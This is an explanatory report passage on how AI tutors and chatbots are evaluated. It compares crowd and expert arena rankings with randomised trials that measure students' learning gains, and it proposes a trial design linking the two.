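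The participants were still ordinary users, not specialists, and they could not compare the chatbots on some qualities. They declared a tie 10 per cent of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65 per cent of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open conversations seldom raise those issues, so participants had no basis for choosing. Written scenarios like Google's might help with this problem, but adding more voters would not.

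Like Arena, HUMAINE sends the same message to both models on every turn. Petrova and colleagues argue that separate conversations may diverge too much to compare fairly. That seems reasonable for requests for information, which made up most of HUMAINE's conversations, but not for tutoring.

### Experts with their own questions

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines expert judges with real tasks. Its site was similar to Arena but open only to clinicians, and American users were checked against a professional network or a national register. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences between 12 models. They asked about their own work, such as which antibiotics to give a patient going home. Judgements took 2.5 minutes on average, although half took 55 seconds or less.

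Only a third of the questions resembled the factual recall questions in medical exams. The rest included treatment decisions, difficult diagnoses and letters to patients. Experts writing a test in advance might well have chosen a different mix.

Presentation influenced the clinicians' preferences despite their expertise. They were more likely to prefer answers with bold text and slightly less likely to prefer those with lists. They gave a reason in 153 cases, mentioning depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in about a fifth. Correcting for style changed the overall ranking little (scores with and without the correction had a correlation of 0.96), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points.

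An expert who asks their own question, such as a doctor asking about a rare disease, may not know the answer, so they can't easily catch a confident mistake. Wu and colleagues accept that wrong but persuasive answers could win. A maths teacher reading a lesson on x² + 2x = 0 doesn't have this problem, because she already knows both roots. The small number of votes also limits the results. The top two models in the main results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and GPT-4o, were 25 points apart, which is less than the margins of error of 30 to 45 points.

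### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test based on real jobs, went further towards careful expert judgement. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task comes with the files needed to do it, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told who had produced which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

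This largely solves the problem of hurried or unqualified voters. It also makes the win rates easier to interpret, because every model is compared with the same standard, a competent person's work. Although the test was OpenAI's own, the best model in 2025 was a competitor's, Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Newer models have replaced all those in the study, so the figure is only of historical interest.

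Even so, the professionals agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. They may have recognised some of the models, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes gave its name. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Layout is part of the quality of a slide show, so favouring good layout is not necessarily a bias.

For tutoring, the main limitation is that nobody talks to the model. It receives full instructions and produces one piece of work, so the judge never sees how it would respond to a confused or stubborn person. The method would suit comparing lesson plans but not the lessons themselves.

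LMArena used GDPval to check its cheaper method. GDPval and Arena Expert ranked the five models they shared in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were only four points apart on Arena Expert, swapped places. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but such a close match would rarely happen by chance. If the result holds up, an organiser who needs only a rough ranking may not need experts.

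### What judgements cost

| Design | Who judges | Whose task | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Anyone | The judge's own | Over 10 million |
| Arena Expert | Anyone with an expert-looking prompt | The judge's own | Votes on about 5.5% of Arena's prompts |
| HUMAINE | Paid adults from chosen groups | The judge's own | About 24,000 comparisons, with five answers each |
| MedArena | Clinicians | The judge's own | 1,571 |
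| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | Written by other professionals | 1,980 for each model |
| Google's learning arena | Educators and other teaching experts | Written by Google's team | 4,306 |

HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, or £2.25 per comparison. Its roughly 24,000 comparisons would have cost about £54,000 in pay, before any fees or staff time. In GDPval, the 1,980 comparisons for each model would take one professional roughly a year of full-time work, at a much higher rate of pay.

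Whether expert panels are too expensive depends on how different the systems are. If reviewers' true preference for one tutor is 61 per cent, the rate at which they chose Gemini over ChatGPT-4o, about 80 independent judgements give a margin of error small enough to separate it from an even split. If the true figure is 51 per cent, as it is for the top two models on Arena, the organiser needs about 9,600. Experts are therefore affordable for finding large differences but far too expensive for finding tiny ones, which a school can probably ignore.

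Because of the cost, researchers are also tempted to do without people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used GDPval tasks to study how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, with a language model as the judge. Three such models gave the same verdict 72 to 77 per cent of the time, so they were fairly consistent with one another, but this doesn't show whether professionals would have agreed with them. OpenAI also offers an automatic grader, which agreed with its professionals 66 per cent of the time, but the company still recommends human experts.

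### Panels that share one outlook

People in the same profession have often had similar training, so a small expert panel may agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. If most of the panel were trained to guide students with questions, they will probably prefer tutor B. Teachers who like to give beginners a worked example first might prefer tutor A, provided it explains each step. Both groups would be judging carefully, but the result would depend on which one the organiser recruited.

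Google's system instructions didn't remove this problem, because the reviewers still had to decide what counted as following them well. A single win rate for the whole panel doesn't show any disagreement between, say, primary and secondary teachers.

An organiser could recruit experts from different countries, subjects and types of school, and publish a separate result for each group, as HUMAINE does for age. But each group would again make few judgements. If Google had divided its reviewers into four equal groups, each would have made about 270 assessments of Gemini against each rival, assuming that Gemini was in every match-up. The margin of error for each group would be at least six percentage points, so only a large difference in outlook would be detectable.

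Crowd arenas collect enough votes for this kind of comparison, but their organisers usually don't know who the voters are. Scale Labs, part of a company that runs its own comparison site, has tried to identify users' professions by taking the latest job titles from their CVs and sorting the titles into 12 groups. It linked 108,176 comparison prompts to professions this way. A tutoring arena could ask voters what and whom they teach, and invite students and parents to vote as separate groups.

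## Whether expert preferences predict learning

An expert ranking of tutors is useful to a school only if students learn more from the tutors that experts prefer. Researchers call this kind of link *validity*. A ranking can be reliable without being valid, because reviewers who agree with one another may all be wrong about what helps students.

To test validity, researchers need a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tutoring. They usually use the *learning gain*, a student's score on a test after tutoring minus their score on a matched test beforehand. If a student answers 9 of 27 questions correctly before a lesson and 13 afterwards, the gain is about 15 percentage points. Google's arena could not measure learning gains because most of the people playing students already knew the material.

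### What the inference assumes

The inference from "experts prefer tutor B" to "students learn more from tutor B" depends on three assumptions. The rubric, or the reviewers' own idea of good teaching, must include what causes learning, reviewers must be able to detect it in a transcript, and real students must respond to the tutor roughly as the role-players did.

For example, tutor B asks what the two terms in x² + 2x have in common. The student learns more this way only if working out the answer teaches more than reading a solution, this student knows enough to try, and a real fifteen-year-old would try.

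Some evidence supports one item on Google's rubric, that a tutor should not give answers away too quickly. *StudentBench* cites an experiment in secondary-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Unrestricted AI help improved students' results on practice problems but lowered their results when they later worked without it. A judge who saw only the practice session could easily have thought the help was working. *StudentBench* also cites a 2026 study by Contractor and Reyes in which knowledge-test scores rose after students had used AI to study and write, so the harm is not universal.

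*TutorMoments-Preview*, a test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measures whether language models agree with experienced teachers about how much help a student needs. It uses 520 moments that the teachers picked out of real maths tutoring sessions. In half of them, the teachers thought the student needed more support, and in the other half they thought the student should do harder thinking. A tutor that always held back would therefore be wrong about half the time. Language models told only to tutor well tended to help too much. But the correct answers in this test are the teachers' majority opinions, so it doesn't show whether the teachers are right about learning.

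### An hour of tutoring between two tests

*StudentBench* comes closest to checking expert opinion against learning, because it measured students' gains and separately asked experts to compare the tutors' work. Handshake AI funded the study and invited about 70,000 students through Handshake's platform. The final analysis included 2,383 adults with a median age of 21, who each received $50 regardless of their scores.

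The students prepared for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Each session covered either the Quantitative or Verbal section, and 86 people did both. In each session, students first took a 27-question test and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test of the same length and difficulty. Former GRE question writers helped create new questions in case the models had seen the old ones in training. The researchers varied which of the two tests came first.

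Each section had 13 AI tutors, and the researchers randomly assigned students among them, keeping the numbers balanced. Each AI tutor got the student's first test and fairly short instructions. It then planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by text chat. The human tutors had written GRE questions or taught for the exam for at least five years. They taught by video call.

Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than the video group (95 per cent range 4.08 to 8.21), and students with a human tutor gained 7.04 points more (3.88 to 10.20). On a 27-question test, either tutor added slightly less than two correct answers. The video group improved by 7.8 points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew what to expect the second time. So more than half of the AI group's improvement would probably have happened without a tutor.

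The study's main finding is that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. This is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small. The researchers set a margin of 4.09 points either way and tested whether the true difference was likely to fall within it. After adjusting for starting scores, AI tutoring was 0.58 points behind human tutoring, with a 90 per cent range from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. That whole range is within the margin, so the result passed the test (p = 0.015).

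The margin of 4.09 points was generous, since it is more than half the benefit of having a human tutor. The narrower range is more informative and suggests that AI tutors were at worst about two points behind. They did better in Quantitative than in Verbal, where they trailed human tutors by 2.19 points and did not pass the equivalence test.

The human side of the comparison also had only 140 sessions, and 102 of them formed a single cluster linked by shared tutors or students. This makes the margin of error uncertain, although the result held when the researchers left out everyone who had taken both sections. They had also removed 186 AI sessions in which students hardly took part. Restoring 184 of these reduced the difference only from 0.58 to 0.43 points.

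Equivalence on the GRE doesn't guarantee equivalence elsewhere. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, December 2026) describes a study in which AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) mentions one AI tool that struggled to give good feedback, so the result may depend heavily on the tool.

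### Clear preferences, similar gains

In the second part of *StudentBench*, 51 expert tutors who had not taught in the first part made 2,028 pairwise reviews. In each review, the reviewer saw a student's marked test and two lesson plans for that student, each with practice problems. The plans appeared in random order, and the reviewer did not know which AI tutors had written them.

Reviewers answered eight comparison questions about each pair. Five were about the plan, including whether it covered the right topics and spent enough time on each. The other three were about whether the practice problems suited the student's mistakes, were the right difficulty and had correct answers. The researchers converted the answers into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, leaving out ties and counting strong preferences twice.

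The experts had clear preferences. Only about 6 per cent of their answers on planning and 13 per cent of those on practice problems were ties. The margins of error did not overlap for most pairs of tutors. Anthropic's models did well in both rankings, particularly the versions of Claude Opus.

The learning gains, shown in the table for the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections, were much closer together. The conversations were also checked automatically for six teaching behaviours, such as asking for an explanation or checking the student's reasoning. The last column gives the average share of conversations in which each behaviour appeared.

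| Tutor (reasoning setting) | Average gain, in points | 95% range | Teaching behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra-high) | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (medium) | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 15.4 | 13.1 to 17.8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low) | 14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (medium) | 14.1 | 12.0 to 16.2 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (off) | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 | 86% |
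| GPT-5.5 (high) | 13.5 | 11.1 to 15.9 | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B (high) | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (off) | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 (medium) | 12.2 | 9.8 to 14.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (low) | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 | 66% |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 | 61% |
| Unrelated videos | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 | – |

The best and worst of the 12 AI tutors are 3.9 points apart. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and 12 equally good tutors would typically show a gap of about 3.9 points by chance. The researchers' test found no significant difference among the 12 (p = 0.755, corrected for running three tests). The order in the table is therefore mostly noise, and it isn't a good reason to choose Gemini 3.5 Flash over Gemini 3.6 Flash.

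There is no sign that the experts' preferences predict this order. The three Opus tutors came first, sixth and tenth for learning. Their average gain was 14.1 points, against 13.7 for the other nine, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers used Opus 5 as the reference for testing the other entries, so it was probably at or near the top of the expert rankings, but it came tenth for learning.

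Calculating an exact rank correlation between the expert scores and the gains would require the study's released data, because the paper plots the scores without listing them. Even the exact figure would not settle much, because only 11 of the 12 tutors have expert scores. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Once the expected noise is removed, the tutors' true effects seem to differ by only about half a point, so even expert scores that matched those true effects perfectly would probably have a correlation of only 0.3 or 0.4 with the measured gains. The study could easily miss a real link between expert preference and learning.

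The paper does list the figures for the six teaching behaviours, and their rank correlation with learning gains is almost zero (−0.01). Human tutors scored lowest for these behaviours, although their students learnt as much as anyone's. This comparison has the same problem with noise, and the check is crude because a single example in an hour is enough for most behaviours, and the human tutors spoke while the AI tutors typed. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that counting good teaching moves in a transcript shows how much a student learnt.

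Small side experiments with the AI tutors' instructions were just as inconclusive. One set of longer instructions told tutors to let students try a problem before giving hints and to ask for explanations, similar to the criteria in Google's rubric. In a pilot with three models, students gained 8.9 points when tutors used the longer instructions for both planning and teaching, and 14.3 points when they used the short ones. With two later models, students gained 3.5 and 4.6 points more with the longer instructions. Chance could explain all of these differences, and the students in the later comparisons took part at different times.

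Tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred tended to have fewer students disputing the marked answers, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across 11 tutors. GPT-5.4 mini had the most disputes, on about 11 per cent of the Quantitative problems that students answered. Students can be wrong when they dispute an answer, but they and the experts probably noticed some of the same errors.

Better materials might not have produced visibly larger gains for several reasons. The experts never judged the conversations, which took up most of the students' hour, and a tutor with a poor plan could still explain things well. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it could not have detected an advantage that appears only weeks later. The study also had no group that worked through practice problems without a tutor. If practice itself produced most of the benefit, tutors of different quality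 would all have produced similar gains.

If the gains are this similar, cost becomes a better basis for choosing between tutors. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, passed its own equivalence test against human tutors (p = 0.044), and its computing cost averaged seven cents a session. The researchers priced a human tutor at $75 an hour.

### Could speed make up for weaker teaching?

The researchers suggest that quick replies are another reason some tutors with low expert scores still taught well. The fastest tutor, GPT-5.4 mini, typically took 1.9 seconds to reply, and the slowest, GPT-5.5 Pro, took 31. Students sent more messages to faster tutors. In the Quantitative sessions, students who sent more messages also solved more practice problems on the first attempt, and those who solved more problems gained more.

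Each link in this chain was statistically clear, but the combined effect on test scores is very small. Replying ten seconds faster went with 5.2 more student messages. Ten more messages went with about half an extra problem solved, and ten more problems solved went with 5.6 more points on the test. Even if every link were causal, replying ten seconds faster would raise a student's score by only about 0.15 points. The whole 29-second gap between the fastest and slowest tutors would account for less than half a point.

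The links may not be causal either. A student who picks up the method quickly will solve more practice problems and do better on the test, however fast the tutor goes. The researchers adjusted for students' starting scores, but those scores don't measure how fast someone learns. None of the links was statistically clear in the Verbal sessions.

Across the 12 tutors, reply time was unrelated to learning gain (a rank correlation of −0.007), so it doesn't explain why the experts' favourites failed to stand out for learning. GPT-5.5 Pro was the slowest and came second for learning, while GPT-5.4 mini was the fastest and came ninth. Speed may still keep students talking, and it presumably matters to the role-players who complained of long delays in Google's arena.

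### LearnLM in UK classrooms

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online maths platform, ran a randomised trial of LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, and the results came out that December in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a written hint about the likely mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomised each chat, so that either a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. The same 17 qualified teachers did both jobs, and the screen did not show students which kind of chat they were having.

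| Help after a wrong answer | Then got the same question right | Got any later question in the unit right | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because students had to answer a question on a new topic without further help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 per cent. Its advantage over written hints is much more certain.

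A tutor can be very good at getting a student past the current question without preparing them equally well for the next one, so the first column would have been a poor substitute for the last. In the first column, human tutors were far better than hints and almost level with LearnLM. On the new topic, their lead over hints was much smaller and they were further behind LearnLM.

These results support LearnLM as a tutor, at least with a teacher watching. They can't show whether arena rankings predict learning, because the trial tested only one AI model. To test a ranking, the researchers would have needed to try some rival models in the same classrooms and see whether students learnt less from them. The trial also used a version of LearnLM built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas Google's arena had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

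The supervision weakens the link further. Tutors sent 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's drafts with no changes or with only a character or two altered, often to remove an emoji. But in the rest, they may have fixed the kind of fault that separates a good tutor from a poor one. A rival model with more faults might have produced similar results after similar editing, though the tutors would have had more work.

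The edits are useful evidence about real students, though. About 44 per cent of them, affecting roughly one draft in nine, changed the pace of a conversation, usually because LearnLM was asking more questions than the student would put up with. One tutor recalled that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Another described students who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. The educators who played students in Google's arena were paid to stay, so they had less reason to leave.

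### What students do with the help

A transcript shows what a student typed to the tutor but often not what they did next. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should include what students do after getting feedback. They analysed 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor sent written feedback, and the student could revise and resubmit the program.

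The researchers compared two versions of the tutor, from autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged the feedback on eight aspects of teaching quality, such as whether it located the mistake and avoided revealing the answer. The model also compared each program with the student's next attempt to estimate how much of the feedback the student had used and how much of that they had applied correctly.

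Students rated 3,869 pieces of feedback. They were more likely to call feedback helpful when they had used more of it and applied it correctly. The odds of a favourable rating were about 50 per cent higher when a student had used all of the feedback than when they had used none. Most aspects of teaching quality had no clear relationship with the ratings, but feedback that offered guidance tended to get better ratings. Feedback that merely identified a mistake tended to get worse ratings, once the researchers accounted for students' use of the feedback.

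Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' behaviour is more strongly related to perceived helpfulness than teaching quality is. The relationships with behaviour were more consistent, but neither behaviour nor teaching quality predicted the helpfulness ratings well. The behaviour model scored 0.0047 and the teaching-quality model 0.0048, where 0 means no improvement on a model without any of these measures. Any effect of teaching quality would also have been hard to detect, because 88 to 100 per cent of the messages met the standard on each aspect.

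The study did not measure learning either. Students can misjudge what has helped them, like the physics students who felt they had learnt less in the class where they learnt more. Students' success in applying feedback can also be a misleading sign of learning. When the 2025 tutor revealed an answer, students correctly applied 79 per cent of the feedback they used, compared with 53 per cent when it did not. The researchers suspect that students were copying. An arena that rewarded tutors for this kind of success would favour the kind of help that did harm in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues.

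Outside an experiment, students may hardly use a tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In the first, about 6,000 Arizona middle-school students had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins for a school year. Only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week or more. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less, but they may have been keener on maths.

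In the second study, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 university professors to add an AI assistant to their classes. The assistant lowered students' engagement and grades. Reviewers could not have told from a good conversation with it that having access to it might make students work less.

### A trial that could test an expert ranking

The most direct test would evaluate the same tutors in both an expert arena and a randomised trial. *StudentBench* tested none of the five models in Google's arena, so the two sets of results can't be combined.

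The organisers would first run the arena and publish its ranking, so that nobody could adjust it later to fit the results. They would then randomly assign real students to the same tutors, with the same instructions and no human editing the messages. Another group would do the practice problems alone. All the students would take a test without AI at the end of the lessons and another a month or more later.

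The choice of tutors matters as much as the number of students. If every tutor is about equally good, the trial can't show whether experts can tell good tutors from bad ones. The organisers should include tutors that experts rate very differently, perhaps even one that just gives answers, provided that students get proper teaching afterwards.

The trial would also have to be large. If students' gains varied as much as they did in *StudentBench*, the trial would need roughly the following numbers of students to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two tutors.

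| True difference in learning gain | Students needed for each tutor |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 230 |
| 2 points | 920 |
| 1 point | 3,700 |

*StudentBench* had about 160 sessions for each tutor. A trial of five tutors with 920 students each would need 4,600 students and $230,000 to pay them $50 each, before the cost of the delayed test. Five tutors can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match between the expert ranking and the ranking by learning gains would be strong evidence. Even a match with one neighbouring pair swapped would be fairly unlikely by chance.

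Experts should also review conversations from the trial, without seeing the test scores. If their preferences predicted learning for real students' conversations but not for role-played ones, the role-play would probably be the problem. If their preferences didn't predict learning for either kind of conversation, the organisers would have to reconsider the rubric, or how much anyone can tell from a transcript.

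Researchers could first try a cheaper version with the conversations that *StudentBench* collected. Educators could read pairs of conversations from students with the same starting score and judge which tutor taught better. The researchers could then check whether that tutor's student had gained more. A quick learner can make a mediocre tutor look good and then do well on the test, so agreement between the judgements and the gains would be encouraging but would not prove that better tutoring caused the larger gain.
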